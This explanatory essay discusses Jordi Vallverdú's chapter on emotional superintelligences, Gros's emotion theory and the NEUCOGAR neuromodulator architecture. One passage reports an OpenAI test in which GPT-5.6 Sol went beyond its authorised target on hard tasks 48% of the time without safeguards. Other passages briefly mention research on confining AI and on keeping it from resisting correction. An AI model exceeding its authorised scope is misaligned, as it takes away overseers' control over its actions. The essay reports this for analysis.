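# Jordi Vallverdú's "The Emotional Nature of Post-Cognitive Singularities"

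## What is the chapter, and which debate does it join?

"The Emotional Nature of Post-Cognitive Singularities" is an essay by Jordi Vallverdú, a philosopher of science and computing at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). It appeared in 2017 as chapter 11 (pages 193 to 208) of *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, a Springer volume edited by Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong. Vallverdú argues that emotional architectures would shape machines more intelligent than people. An emotional architecture is a system design in which emotion-like states regulate attention, learning, memory or choice. "Post-cognitive" is Vallverdú's own label, not a standard term.

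A technological singularity is a conjectured point after which machine intelligence changes the world so much that prediction fails. Most accounts centre on a superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at achieving goals across many domains. The two ideas are distinct, though writers often conflate them. In the volume's opening chapter, *Introduction to the Technological Singularity*, Armstrong (2017) complains that people use "singularity" in varying and ambiguous ways. Armstrong also argues that an AI of roughly human ability could become extremely powerful by several routes, some of which do not require superintelligence.

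### The intelligence explosion

The oldest argument for a singularity comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Much of the later literature on AI risk is about that condition.

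A simple numerical version of the argument shows where the word "singularity" gets its mathematical connotation. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes AI systems faster. The first doubling of their speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to four years. At the end of each doubling, t years from the start, speed is 4/(4 − t) times its original level, which grows without limit as t approaches 4. Physical limits would stop the process before then. The model also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the one before, each one lasts two years, and growth is exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Two chapters of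 the 2017 volume address these weaknesses. Andrew Majot and Yampolskiy write about diminishing returns in self-improving AI, and Kent Peacock writes about energy.

Philosophers mostly wrote little about the subject until 2010, when David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". Chalmers broke Good's reasoning into premises that critics could challenge one at a time. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level (AI+), and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, roughly speaking. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers wars, deliberate bans and lack of interest.

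The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that can be improved to create greater intelligence. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce much greater intelligence just by getting better at reproduction. Programming might be extendible, since a better programmer can write a better program. The step from AI+ to AI++ also requires that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. A critic can accept human-level machine intelligence and still reject either step.

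Chalmers also asked what values such machines would have, whether they would be conscious, and whether a person could survive being uploaded into one. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to the article, and the guest editor sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, science fiction writers and others. But emotion has no role in the core argument. Its premises are about intelligence and the capacity to design more of it, and they don't depend on whether the machines have anything like fear and desire.

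### From whether to how

Springer had already published a large collection on the singularity, *Singularity Hypotheses*, in the same Frontiers Collection series. Its contributors assessed the idea itself, and sceptics had their own section. Vallverdú contributed a two-page comment on Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's chapter about machine ethics.

Callaghan and colleagues, by contrast, present the 2017 volume as an account of the risks that a singularity poses to society and of what society and technologists can do to make its effects positive. Its fourteen chapters fall into an introduction and three parts, which cover the risks of the journey to a singularity and responses to them, managing that journey, and looking back over it. Armstrong explains why this work should go ahead without agreement on whether or when a singularity will come. Experts have a poor record at predicting AI, which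 he attributes to both theoretical and empirical reasons. He does not think this justifies waiting, because someone who is confident that advanced AI will be safe is also making a prediction, and the evidence does not justify that much confidence.

Vallverdú's chapter is in Part II, "Managing the Singularity Journey", but it has little in common with the chapters that give the book its character. Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy fill all of Part I, some 75 pages, with a survey of catastrophic risks from advanced AI and proposed responses, from regulation to confining the system to giving it safe motives. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum apply risk analysis to the research and development that might lead to a superintelligence. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a technical programme for aligning machine goals with human interests. They ask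 how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how designers could specify what goals it should have, and how to keep it from resisting correction.

Soares and Fallenstein treat the machine as an agent with a goal, a model of the world and a rule for choosing actions. They worry that the goal will be subtly wrong and that the machine will pursue it very well. Their account does not require the machine to have emotions. Vallverdú writes about the make-up of the machine's mind, which puts the chapter closer to philosophy of mind than to risk management. The neighbouring chapters are also outside the main debate. David Koepsell asks whether anyone could patent the singularity, and Graham Clarke takes a psychoanalytic approach to it.

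Other writers had nonetheless raised the question of machine feeling. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, had predicted machines that would match or exceed people in emotional intelligence too. In *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger suggested that human thinking is so efficient because people suffer so much. He then asked whether suffering must be part of any machine intelligence worth talking about, or whether it is only an accident of how humans evolved, with fragile bodies in dangerous surroundings. Claudius Gros, a physicist in Frankfurt, came close to Vallverdú's position in lecture slides from 2017. He reasoned that more intelligence opens up more options for action, and that more options need a more sophisticated system for weighing them. He expected intelligences beyond the human level to be "hyperemotional"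 in the sophistication of their emotions rather than in their intensity.

Others took the same link between thinking and feeling as a reason to doubt the singularity. The journal *Information* ran a special issue in 2017 and 2018 on whether the singularity was a fallacy or an opportunity. One of its articles, *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?* (2017), assumes that there can be no singularity unless computers can become conscious. Another, *Love, Emotion and the Singularity* (2018), uses romantic love to show how far human thought and emotion are intertwined, and argues that human cognition is inconceivable without embodiment. In this literature, embodiment is the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in a world. If that view is right, extra computing power alone could not give a program on a server everything it needs to think.

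That objection applies only to people who expect a singularity to come from machines that think as humans do. Good's argument requires just a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Chalmers's requires little more. So anyone making a claim like Vallverdú's has to explain why emotion would matter to a system that was not designed to copy a human being.

### Vallverdú and synthetic emotions

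Vallverdú worked in the philosophy of science before he studied machines. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Vallverdú, 2020) lists a 2002 doctorate from UAB and early papers on scientific controversies, including whether saccharin causes cancer and the carbon dating of the Turin Shroud. He also holds a degree in traditional music. He began working on emotion in 2005, when he and the philosopher David Casacuberta started a ten-year project called Synthetic Emotions in Technological Environments.

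A synthetic emotion is a state that designers build into a machine to serve some of the functions that emotion serves in animals, whether or not the machine feels anything. For example, an engineer could give a robot a state that works like fear, in that it interrupts other tasks, narrows attention to a threat and makes retreat more likely, without settling whether the robot is afraid in the way a dog is. Vallverdú has not always kept to this cautious sense, however. He was editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions*, whose first volume dates from 2010, and in an article for his university's science magazine, Vallverdú (2014) told readers that the journal was oriented towards future machines that would feel as well as think. He was equally confident in an undated call for papers on what he named "cyberphenomenology", where he expected "complex machines with consciousness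 and emotional interactions".

By the time of the singularity chapter, Vallverdú had been publishing on emotion and machines for a decade, several times with engineers. He and Casacuberta published "The Panic Room", a paper on synthetic emotions, in 2008, and edited a handbook on synthetic emotions and sociable robots the following year. In 2011 he held a research fellowship at a laboratory in Kyoto, and he later published with its head, Toyoaki Nishida, on fake empathy in robots. With Gabriele Trovato, an engineer at Waseda University in Tokyo, he wrote a 2016 paper on what they called emotional affordances, the cues that carry emotional meaning between a person and a robot. UABDivulga's *Los nuevos amigos 4.0, aspectos emocionales para la interacción humano-robot* (2017) introduced that paper to a general audience as a response to the need for better interaction between people and robots,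 in settings from medical care to leisure.

While Vallverdú was writing about the emotions of superintelligent machines, he was also helping to design emotion-like states for ordinary ones. He did this with Max Talanov and other computer scientists, many of them at universities in Kazan and Innopolis in Russia, and their series of papers is the work closest to the chapter. The group looked for counterparts in computing systems to neuromodulators, which are brain chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They named the resulting design NEUCOGAR, for "neuromodulating cognitive architecture". The main papers on it came out in 2015 and 2016, just before the singularity chapter, and further papers on noradrenaline and serotonin followed in 2017 and 2018.

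In later statements, he is more guarded about the engineering. In 2019 he published a paper with Valentina Franzoni and Alfredo Milani on errors, biases and overconfidence in artificial emotional modelling. Summarizing that paper for general readers, Vallverdú (2021) concluded that people who design machines with emotional features make many errors and unfounded assumptions, and that controlling how emotions enter the machines that accompany us is vitally important. By then his main project was on causality in deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems, funded by a five-year research award that began in 2020. UAB credits him with 19 books, more than 106 peer-reviewed papers, and online courses that have enrolled over 200,000 students.

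### Reception

Other scholars have rarely cited the chapter. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), an automated citation index, lists four citations for it as of 1 February 2024. It lists 31 for the 2016 paper in which Vallverdú, Talanov and their colleagues described their cognitive architecture, and 83 for his most cited work there, a comparison of the early chatbot Eliza with modern dialogue systems. Twenty-seven of the hundred items listed had more citations than the chapter, though many of the rest are reprints or single chapters of his own books.

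Four citations is probably an undercount. Exaly listed 615 citations for all of Vallverdú's work in 2024, whereas Google Scholar had already found 1,037 by March 2020, according to Vallverdú. Google Scholar covers more sources, including theses, reports and conference papers. But even two or three times as many citations would be few for a seven-year-old work, and the index does not show whether the citing authors accepted the thesis, disputed it or mentioned it in passing.

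Callaghan and colleagues' book as a whole got a warmer reception. Booksellers quote a reviewer who found the papers well written and praised the editors for "presenting all sides of the AGI issue". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with human-level ability across most tasks.

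## Why would a superintelligence have emotions?

Neither the text of Vallverdú's chapter nor an abstract of it was available, so the argument below is a reconstruction from his other work of the period, and the chapter may put it differently. The main source is *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* (2016), by Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues. The other is a conference abstract, Vallverdú's *Why Robots Must Have Synthetic Emotions?* (2017). Neither settles what "post-cognitive" means in the chapter's title. The argument runs roughly as follows:

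1. In people and other animals, emotions are the main regulators of cognition. They affect attention, motivation and the choice of strategy, among other things.
2. This regulation is part of thinking itself. It does not come from a separate module attached to a reasoning system that would work without it.
3. Data mining and deep learning find new connections between data, but they do not give a machine new ways to deal with data.
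4. A machine that acts autonomously needs such new ways, and an emotional architecture can supply them.
5. A superintelligence would be an autonomous machine of this kind.

Therefore a superintelligence would have an emotional architecture, which would shape how it thinks.

The first four premises paraphrase the 2016 paper. The fifth is an inference, because that paper is about ordinary computers. The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. Vallverdú and colleagues say only that they expect emotional architectures to deliver the new ways of dealing with data. Their experiment simulates the effect of dopamine on one brain pathway and does not compare a machine with emotions to one without them. Vallverdú is more cautious in the 2017 abstract than in its title. He asks whether synthetic emotions should be a fundamental part of robots, and says emotional mechanisms "could"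 affect or help a robot's reasoning as they do a person's.

Premises 1 and 2 describe animals, so someone who accepts both can still ask why a machine with no evolutionary history would need what animals need. Claudius Gros, a physicist in Frankfurt, gives the most developed answer.

### The motivational problem

Gros first published his argument in the *Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics* (2009), which Vallverdú and Casacuberta edited. He starts from what he calls the motivational problem, the question of what to do at any given moment. The answer is obvious for a starving animal, but a well-fed animal in no danger has many options, and the need to survive does not determine which it should choose. Gros argues that logic does not determine this either. A person can use logic to find the quickest way to a concert hall, but not to decide whether to prefer the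 violin concert to the cello concert. In his view, instincts and emotions set the basic goals, even in humans, and reasoning only helps to pursue them. David Hume said much the same about reason and the passions in the eighteenth century.

On this account emotions rank options and also direct attention. In *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, Gros (2021) follows psychologists who think the main effect of fear is to turn a person's thoughts to the danger, so that they can solve the problem if there is a chance to, rather than to make them run away. Moods work more broadly, and can lead an animal to behave quite differently in the same place. In an exploiting mood, it concentrates on one task and acts decisively. In an exploring mood, it is curious and easily distracted, and learns more about its surroundings.

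Bodies also regulate themselves in many ways that nobody would call emotional. Gros proposes that emotional control processes differ from these in having a preferred level of activity. Suppose a machine has a process for recognising sensory input. If nothing activates the process for a long time, the machine is "bored", and if the process never stops, the machine is "stressed". Either departure from the preferred level produces a negative learning signal, so the machine learns to avoid similar situations. Anger works the same way in people, who try to reduce it and feel rewarded when they succeed. Gros admitted in 2009 that there was no direct clinical evidence for this as a general account of emotion.

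An alternative to emotions is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome so that the machine can choose whichever scores highest. Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, accepts that this works very well for limited tasks such as chess, but doubts that anyone could write such a function for a general intelligence, or that the machine could compute it in time. He argues that information, time and computing power stay scarce however clever the machine is. In a chaotic world, each extension of a forecast multiplies the computing it requires. The machine also has to predict other intelligent agents that are trying to predict it.

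Gros uses this reasoning to forecast "hyperemotional" superhuman minds. An animal that only sleeps and forages has no use for dozens of moods, and he points out that humans, who have far more options, are both the most intellectual and the most emotional species. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all the animals compared inherited related nervous systems, so the correlation can't show that an unrelated design would follow the same rule.

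Gros is not committed to the view that a singularity will happen. He speculated in 2011 that any mind might be too simple to understand the system it runs on, which would rule out an intelligence explosion. He called this idea "handwaving" and accepted that engineers might still reach human-level AI by trial and error.

### An agent with too many options

Gros illustrates his proposal with an agent that can play chess, play Go or join a chat. Suppose it has to plan its next ten activities. With three options there are 3^10, or 59,049, plans, and it can easily check them all. With twenty options there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, and checking a billion plans a second would take nearly three hours. Planning fifteen activities ahead would take about a thousand years. A computer a thousand times faster could add only two activities to the plan in the same time, so speed does not help much.

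Gros's agent does not look ahead at all. After each activity, it classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. A game might count as boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout, and as challenging if that chance fell dangerously low at some point. Over time, the agent learns how often each activity produces each result. It also has a "character", which is a preset target for how often it should have each kind of experience. Here is a version with invented numbers:

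| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The agent has to find the mixture of activities whose average matches the target. It should play Go half the time and split the rest equally between chess and chat. Its rate of challenging experiences is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3, which matches the target, as do the other two columns. When no exact match exists, the agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/p), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here P is the target rate of each kind of experience and p is the actual rate. The divergence is zero for the mixture above and about 0.012 for equal time on all three activities.

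Bad luck can temporarily move the agent's mix of experiences away from its target. If five of its last ten activities were boring and only one was challenging, it has had too much boredom (0.5 against a target of 0.2) and too little challenge (0.1 against 0.3). Gros treats these gaps as emotional drives, which would lead the agent to play Go because it is often challenging and rarely boring.

The method needs little memory, since an agent with twenty activities keeps only sixty numbers. It is also general, because boredom means the same thing in chess as in an activity the agent's builders never thought of. But two features of the example weaken the conclusion Gros draws from it.

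One objection is that the agent did not choose its character. A programmer set the target, and the agent minimises a single quantity, much as a utility maximiser maximises one. Gros could fairly reply that no mind picks its most basic values and that genes set ours. But in that case, emotion is one way for a designer to give a machine its goals, and the argument does not show that it's the only way.

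An agent can also avoid checking every plan without having emotions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, estimates how good a position is and searches only the promising moves. Gros's agent uses the same kind of estimate to decide whether a game was boring. So the shortage of time shows that a capable agent needs quick, rough evaluations, but not that these must work across every domain and have preferred levels, as Gros's emotions do. He had not tested the framework either, and in 2021 he wrote that nobody had yet developed detailed protocols for doing so.

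### Needing, helping and wanting

People who expect a superintelligence to have emotions may mean that intelligence needs emotion, that emotion helps intelligence, or that builders will add emotion because people want it. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Commercial demand for emotional machines is a poor guide to whether a superintelligence would have emotions. Some builders do want such machines. When SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, introduced the robot Pepper, he said his company was "putting emotion into the robot and giving it a heart". But in Good's intelligence explosion, machines design later machines, and they might well drop a feature that existed only to please customers. Vallverdú and colleagues also reject commercial demand as the reason for their own work. They say that emotional architectures come from the need for better autonomous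 systems, not from an interest in how people and robots get along.

The claim that emotion helps is weaker, and probably true in some cases. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to build emotion into AI, reports an argument that artificial emotions could make an agent more intelligent by improving its understanding of people. An engineer could test this by adding an emotion-like state to an agent and measuring the difference. Even a large improvement would not show that every superintelligence will have emotions, since some other mechanism might work as well or better.

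Only the claim that intelligence needs emotion supports a prediction about superintelligence in general, but a single counterexample could refute that claim. Gros makes it in the *Handbook*, concluding that higher-level cognitive systems without emotional control are unlikely to exist. By 2021 he was calling a wide range of emotional states necessary for AI at or above the human level. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa has likewise argued that attention, problem solving and planning require emotion to be integrated with cognition.

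### The test against current AI

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good candidate. In September 2026 it scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as Li Shuiqing (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Later that month it solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and describes no emotional component.

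Deep learning has turned out to do far more than find connections between data, and nobody had to build an emotional architecture first. This counts against premise 3 of the reconstructed argument, and it is also hard to reconcile with the view that high-level problem solving requires a purpose-built emotional system.

Gros's argument holds up better, because a mathematics benchmark gives the machine its goal. He wrote in 2011 that an AI needs no goals of its own if people give it tasks, and that such systems might always be the better investment. But he expected them to be narrow, like chess software that cannot steer a car, and he thought a system built by connecting many such programs might never become fully general. He also found it implausible that a hyper-intelligent robot would wait "emotionless in its corner" until its human boss called. A language model waits in much this way when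 nobody is using it, and it can then work on mathematics, software or a tax return. He did not anticipate a system that is this broad but does not set its own goals. This matters for the singularity because people could tell such a machine to design a better one.

A defender might still argue that GPT-6 Astra's software engineering score shows it lacks something emotions would provide, but the evidence is weak. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 for mathematics on the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A large software project involves more choices about what to do next than a set mathematics problem does, and emotions are supposed to weigh such choices. But the three-point gap between the models is small, and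 it would point to a missing emotional system only if Claude Fable 5.1 had one and GPT-6 Astra did not.

In a test that bears more directly on judgement, OpenAI checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Knowing when to give up is a kind of judgement, and OpenAI does not attribute the change to synthetic emotion.

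The defender's best reply is that training produces the functions of emotion without anyone planning it. Researchers have found emotion-like representations inside language models, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, takes this as evidence that pressure towards general intelligence naturally produces emotion-like structure. The paper adds that, as far as anyone can tell, the models do not feel anything. If training does produce these functions, GPT-6 Astra is not a counterexample, because it may have an emotional architecture that its builders never designed.

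This reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires emotion. Language models learn to predict text written by emotional creatures, so they may have picked up emotional structure whether or not it makes them more intelligent. Researchers could test this by looking for the same structure in capable systems that never learned from human text, or by suppressing it in a language model and seeing whether its mathematics gets worse. Anyone defending the claim also has to say in advance what would count as a mind without emotion. If any process that ranks options is an emotion, then every chess program has emotions and the claim is true by definition.

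### Does it need a body?

Gros and Vallverdú both focus mainly on what emotions do. Gros expects synthetic emotions to serve the same functions as human ones without necessarily feeling the same, and Vallverdú and colleagues want to use ordinary computers to reproduce the effects of emotions without simulating a whole brain. Brett Lunceford disagrees with this approach in *Love, Emotion and the Singularity*. He thinks that emotion cannot exist without a body, and that a robot like Pepper only displays the signs of emotion.

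Lunceford's case rests on the biology of romantic love. Love involves hormones as well as brain activity, and in new couples each partner's hormone levels influence the other's. It also seems to work as a commitment device. People in love often believe they have found the one right person among billions, which helps them stop considering anyone else. That fits Gros's theory rather well, since emotion ends a search that could otherwise go on forever. Lunceford, however, concludes that any singularity surpassing human cognition must be embodied, part organic and part machine. He expects it to arrive slowly, if at all, as people add technology to their own bodies.

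Lunceford's argument is weakest where it moves from "embodied" to "organic". A robot has a body, with sensors to read and a battery to keep charged, and Lunceford does not show why flesh is necessary for anything except the human experience of love. A program that stops comparing alternatives once it has chosen one gets the benefit of commitment without hormones. He would call that a simulacrum of love, and he may be right. But he is arguing against Kurzweil's forecast of emotionally intelligent machines, and he grants that machines may think in ways completely foreign to us. A superintelligence that thought in such ways would not need to love anyone, so it would not need the organic body that he says love requires.

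## How could emotions be built into a machine?

Vallverdú and colleagues designed NEUCOGAR on the premise that emotion is part of thinking rather than a separate module. The engineering project is distinct from Vallverdú's chapter on the singularity, but it shows what an emotional architecture might look like in an ordinary computer.

The group worked with three neuromodulators. Dopamine plays a part in reward, motivation and movement. Serotonin affects mood, sleep and aggression, among other things. Noradrenaline affects attention and plays a part in stress and the fight-or-flight response. To build emotions from these chemicals, the group had to specify which mixture corresponds to each emotion, and then what each chemical would do in a computer.

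### Lövheim's cube

To link chemicals to emotions, they borrowed a model that the Swedish researcher Hugo Lövheim published in 2012. Lövheim treats the levels of the three chemicals as the axes of a cube. Each of the cube's eight corners is a different combination of low and high levels, and he assigns one basic emotion to each corner. He took the emotions from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who believed that people have eight innate "affects" and gave most of them two names, one for the mild form and one for the intense form, such as fear/terror.

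The cube is easy to program. Pinheiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring extensions of neurotransmitter-based emotion models*, use a larger version, with 24 emotions at 52 points, for characters in computer games. Each character has three numbers for its levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, and the program finds the nearest emotion. For example, if only the eight corners are used, a character at (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.41 from fear at (0, 1, 0) and about 0.75 from anger at (0, 1, 1). The program therefore treats the character as afraid, and the game can use this to choose the character's next action.

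The cube may not be true of brains. It places fear at high dopamine, which looks odd because dopamine is best known for its role in reward. As Pinheiro and colleagues explain, Lövheim's answer is that fear also reinforces habits, especially habits of avoiding danger. The cube also places fear at low noradrenaline, which is harder to defend. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monoamine Neurotransmitters Control Basic Emotions and Affect Major Depressive Disorders*, link dopamine to joy, serotonin to disgust and sadness, and noradrenaline to both fear and anger, though they describe the evidence on how these chemicals affect emotion as mixed. On their account, fear and anger have the same chemistry, and people facing a threat feel one or the other depending on whether they think they can cope with it. If so, a machine could not tell the two apart from its chemical levels alone.

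### From chemicals to computing

Vallverdú and colleagues then chose five measurable properties of a computer and assigned the chemicals to them:

- Computing utilisation is how busy the processors are on average. Dopamine and serotonin raise it.
- Computing distribution is how unevenly the work is spread, measured as the variance between processors. Noradrenaline concentrates the work on the current activity.
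- Memory distribution is the same measure for memory, and also depends on noradrenaline.
- Storage volume is the amount of data the system uses. Dopamine and serotonin raise it, because strong emotions leave lasting memories.
- Storage bandwidth is the number of connections between processing and data nodes. Serotonin raises it.

Combining these rules with the cube gives a prediction for each emotion. The last two columns below assume that dopamine and serotonin count equally.

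| Emotion | Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline | Computing load | Work is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | Low | Low | Low | Low | Spread out |
| Distress | Low | Low | High | Low | Concentrated |
| Fear | Low | High | Low | Medium | Spread out |
| Anger | Low | High | High | Medium | Concentrated |
| Disgust | High | Low | Low | Medium | Spread out |
| Surprise | High | Low | High | Medium | Concentrated |
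| Joy | High | High | Low | High | Spread out |
| Interest | High | High | High | High | Concentrated |

Suppose a delivery robot with four processors, each 20% busy, sees a car coming towards it. The robot enters the fear state, so its dopamine rises while its serotonin and noradrenaline stay low. The extra dopamine raises the average load, say to 50%, and makes the robot store more of what its sensors record. Because noradrenaline is low, the work stays evenly spread, with every processor at 50% and a variance of zero. An angry robot would have the same dopamine and serotonin levels but high noradrenaline. Its average load might also be 50%, but with one processor at 95% working on the car and the other three at 35%, giving a variance of 675.

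So the frightened robot thinks harder about everything, while the angry robot thinks about the car. This is backwards if fear mainly turns attention to the danger, as the psychologists Gros follows believe. Moving fear to a corner with high noradrenaline, as Jiang and colleagues' account suggests, would fix this, but would require redrawing the cube.

The mapping also doesn't make the robot act. It only changes the processor's load, and Vallverdú and colleagues acknowledge that this is not enough. Further algorithms would have to monitor processor activity and memory, work out the simulated chemical levels from them and react, for example by moving a frightened robot out of the road. The group left these algorithms for later.

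### What the simulations did

The group tested only the dopamine axis in 2016. They used NEST, a program that simulates networks of spiking neurons, to model the pathway that carries dopamine from the substantia nigra to the striatum and helps control movement. In the model, the cortex excites the striatum, and signals can then take two routes. On the direct route, the striatum suppresses a region that normally holds back the thalamus, so the thalamus fires more and excites the cortex. The indirect route has the opposite effect. Dopamine shifts activity towards the direct route.

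Each run simulated 1,000 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds the group released dopamine, and firing increased in the thalamus and the motor cortex until about 550 milliseconds. The group interpreted the extra firing as a rise in computing utilisation. They also argued that it strengthened the connections between neurons, which they counted as more persistent storage. In a companion study published the same year, the group simulated 1,000 milliseconds of the dopamine system, using the rat brain as its model, and called the outcome a "fear-like" state.

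The state simulated in the architecture paper is hard to recognize as fear. Nothing in the simulation perceives a threat, since the researchers released the dopamine themselves. The model also leaves out the amygdala, the brain region neuroscientists most often associate with learning to fear things, and a burst of firing in the motor cortex would look just as much like excitement. High dopamine doesn't single out fear either, because four of the cube's eight corners have it, including joy. The group expected that adding serotonin would let the model cover joy, fear, disgust and humiliation, the four corners with low noradrenaline, so they seem to have counted a missing chemical as a low one. On that reading, a model with only dopamine can represent only humiliation or fear, and the simulated state counts as fear because serotonin and noradrenaline were left out.

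The claim about computing power also has a simpler explanation. A simulator has to process every spike, so a network that fires more makes its host computer work harder, just as a video game does when more characters are on the screen. The effect would count as regulation only if the simulated dopamine changed how the computer did some other task, such as planning a route, but the 2016 experiment didn't include one.

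Two years later the group had added the other chemicals. *Simulation of serotonin mechanisms in NEUCOGAR cognitive architecture* (Distefano, 2018) describes a "disgust-like" state, again over 1,000 milliseconds, in a model with both serotonin and dopamine. It proposes that inhibition can block a system's behaviour and, if it is strong and lasts long enough, push the whole system into a general emotional state. Leukhin, Talanov and colleagues then simulated all three monoamine systems of the rat brain and all eight emotions in *Bio-plausible simulation of three monoamine systems to replicate emotional phenomena*. Dopamine and noradrenaline increased the computing resources a state used, and serotonin reduced them.

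This result doesn't fit the 2016 mapping well. In that mapping, serotonin raised the load together with dopamine, and noradrenaline changed where the work went rather than how much there was. The two papers may not measure quite the same quantity, but a design that is supposed to translate brain chemistry into computing should at least get the direction of the effects right. Leukhin and colleagues present the work as a validation of Lövheim's cube, but it can't do much to validate the cube because they used the cube to define the eight states. Testing it would require measuring the three chemicals in animals or people during different emotions.

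The mapping was still changing in 2022. In *Neuropunk Revolution. Hacking Cognitive Systems towards Cyborgs 3.0*, Talanov, Vallverdú and colleagues (2022) assign memory distribution to dopamine, although in 2016 it was assigned to noradrenaline. They also say they "assume" that the neuromodulators indirectly influence the host computer, which is a fair word because the influence has not been demonstrated.

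### Vallverdú's own warnings

Vallverdú made much bolder claims when he presented the 2018 results to general readers in UABDivulga's *Scared computers* (2019). He wrote that the group had demonstrated that AI systems and robots could use mechanisms inspired by biology to manage their own resources efficiently, and that the future of emotional machines was already in our hands "and, perhaps soon, in their own ones". But finding that some simulated states use more resources than others does not show that having them would help a machine manage its resources better. Operating systems have allocated processor time and memory for decades without emotions, so the natural test is to compare a machine that has simulated neuromodulators with ordinary scheduling software.

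Later the same year, he joined the critics of such claims. In *Errors, biases and overconfidence in artificial emotional modeling* (2019), he, Franzoni and Milani argued that new research was repeating old design errors and adding others. The field was growing quickly as sensors became cheaper and machine learning improved, and apps and AI assistants already recognised emotions or acted them out.

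Vallverdú (2021), in *Anthropomorphic Transfer to Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether any machine really has emotions, and his answer is "clear and direct: no". He thinks people see emotions in machines because they need to perceive the world emotionally. They believe the sky is angry when it rains, and that a robot is angry when it frowns and closes its mouth. He says researchers overestimate the benefits of emotional machines but underestimate their power over people. Users are more likely to follow directions from a kind but assertive artificial voice than from one that sounds unsure.

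Vallverdú also objects to simplistic models of emotion. His example is the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of six basic emotions, which he says suits the way engineers work but is neither correct nor universal. He blames a lack of interdisciplinary research in a field where Western men project their own views of emotion onto the machines they design. His criticism also applies to NEUCOGAR, though he doesn't say so. Tomkins's eight affects are another short list of supposedly universal emotions, and a cube with eight labelled corners is very convenient for programmers. The following year he co-authored *Neuropunk Revolution*, which uses the same cube without mentioning the problem.

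### Would the machine feel anything?

Even a working version of NEUCOGAR would face the objection that regulating computation is not the same as feeling something. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without feeling cold. Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction in animals. LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, proposes that researchers should focus less on whether animals consciously feel what people feel, and more on the survival circuits that people and other animals share. Experimenters can study how such a circuit detects a threat and organises a defence without knowing whether the animal is afraid. Researchers also disagree about what fear is. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, reports that some refuse to apply the word to animals at all, because we can't know whether they feel afraid. Since researchers disagree even about whether a living rat can be called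 afraid, simulating part of its brain won't settle whether a computer can.

The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet, and functionalists think emotions are more like addition. This reply gives little support to NEUCOGAR as it stands, because the group's dopamine burst does so few of the things that fear does. Vallverdú and colleagues themselves call it an unproven hypothesis that consciousness could be simulated on top of such basic functions.

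Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, starts from functionalism and asks whether an engineer could build the control functions of emotion without the features that major theories associate with consciousness. He warns that a machine that expresses emotion but feels nothing could draw people into false relationships, and that one that uses emotion-like control might have experiences that nobody can verify.

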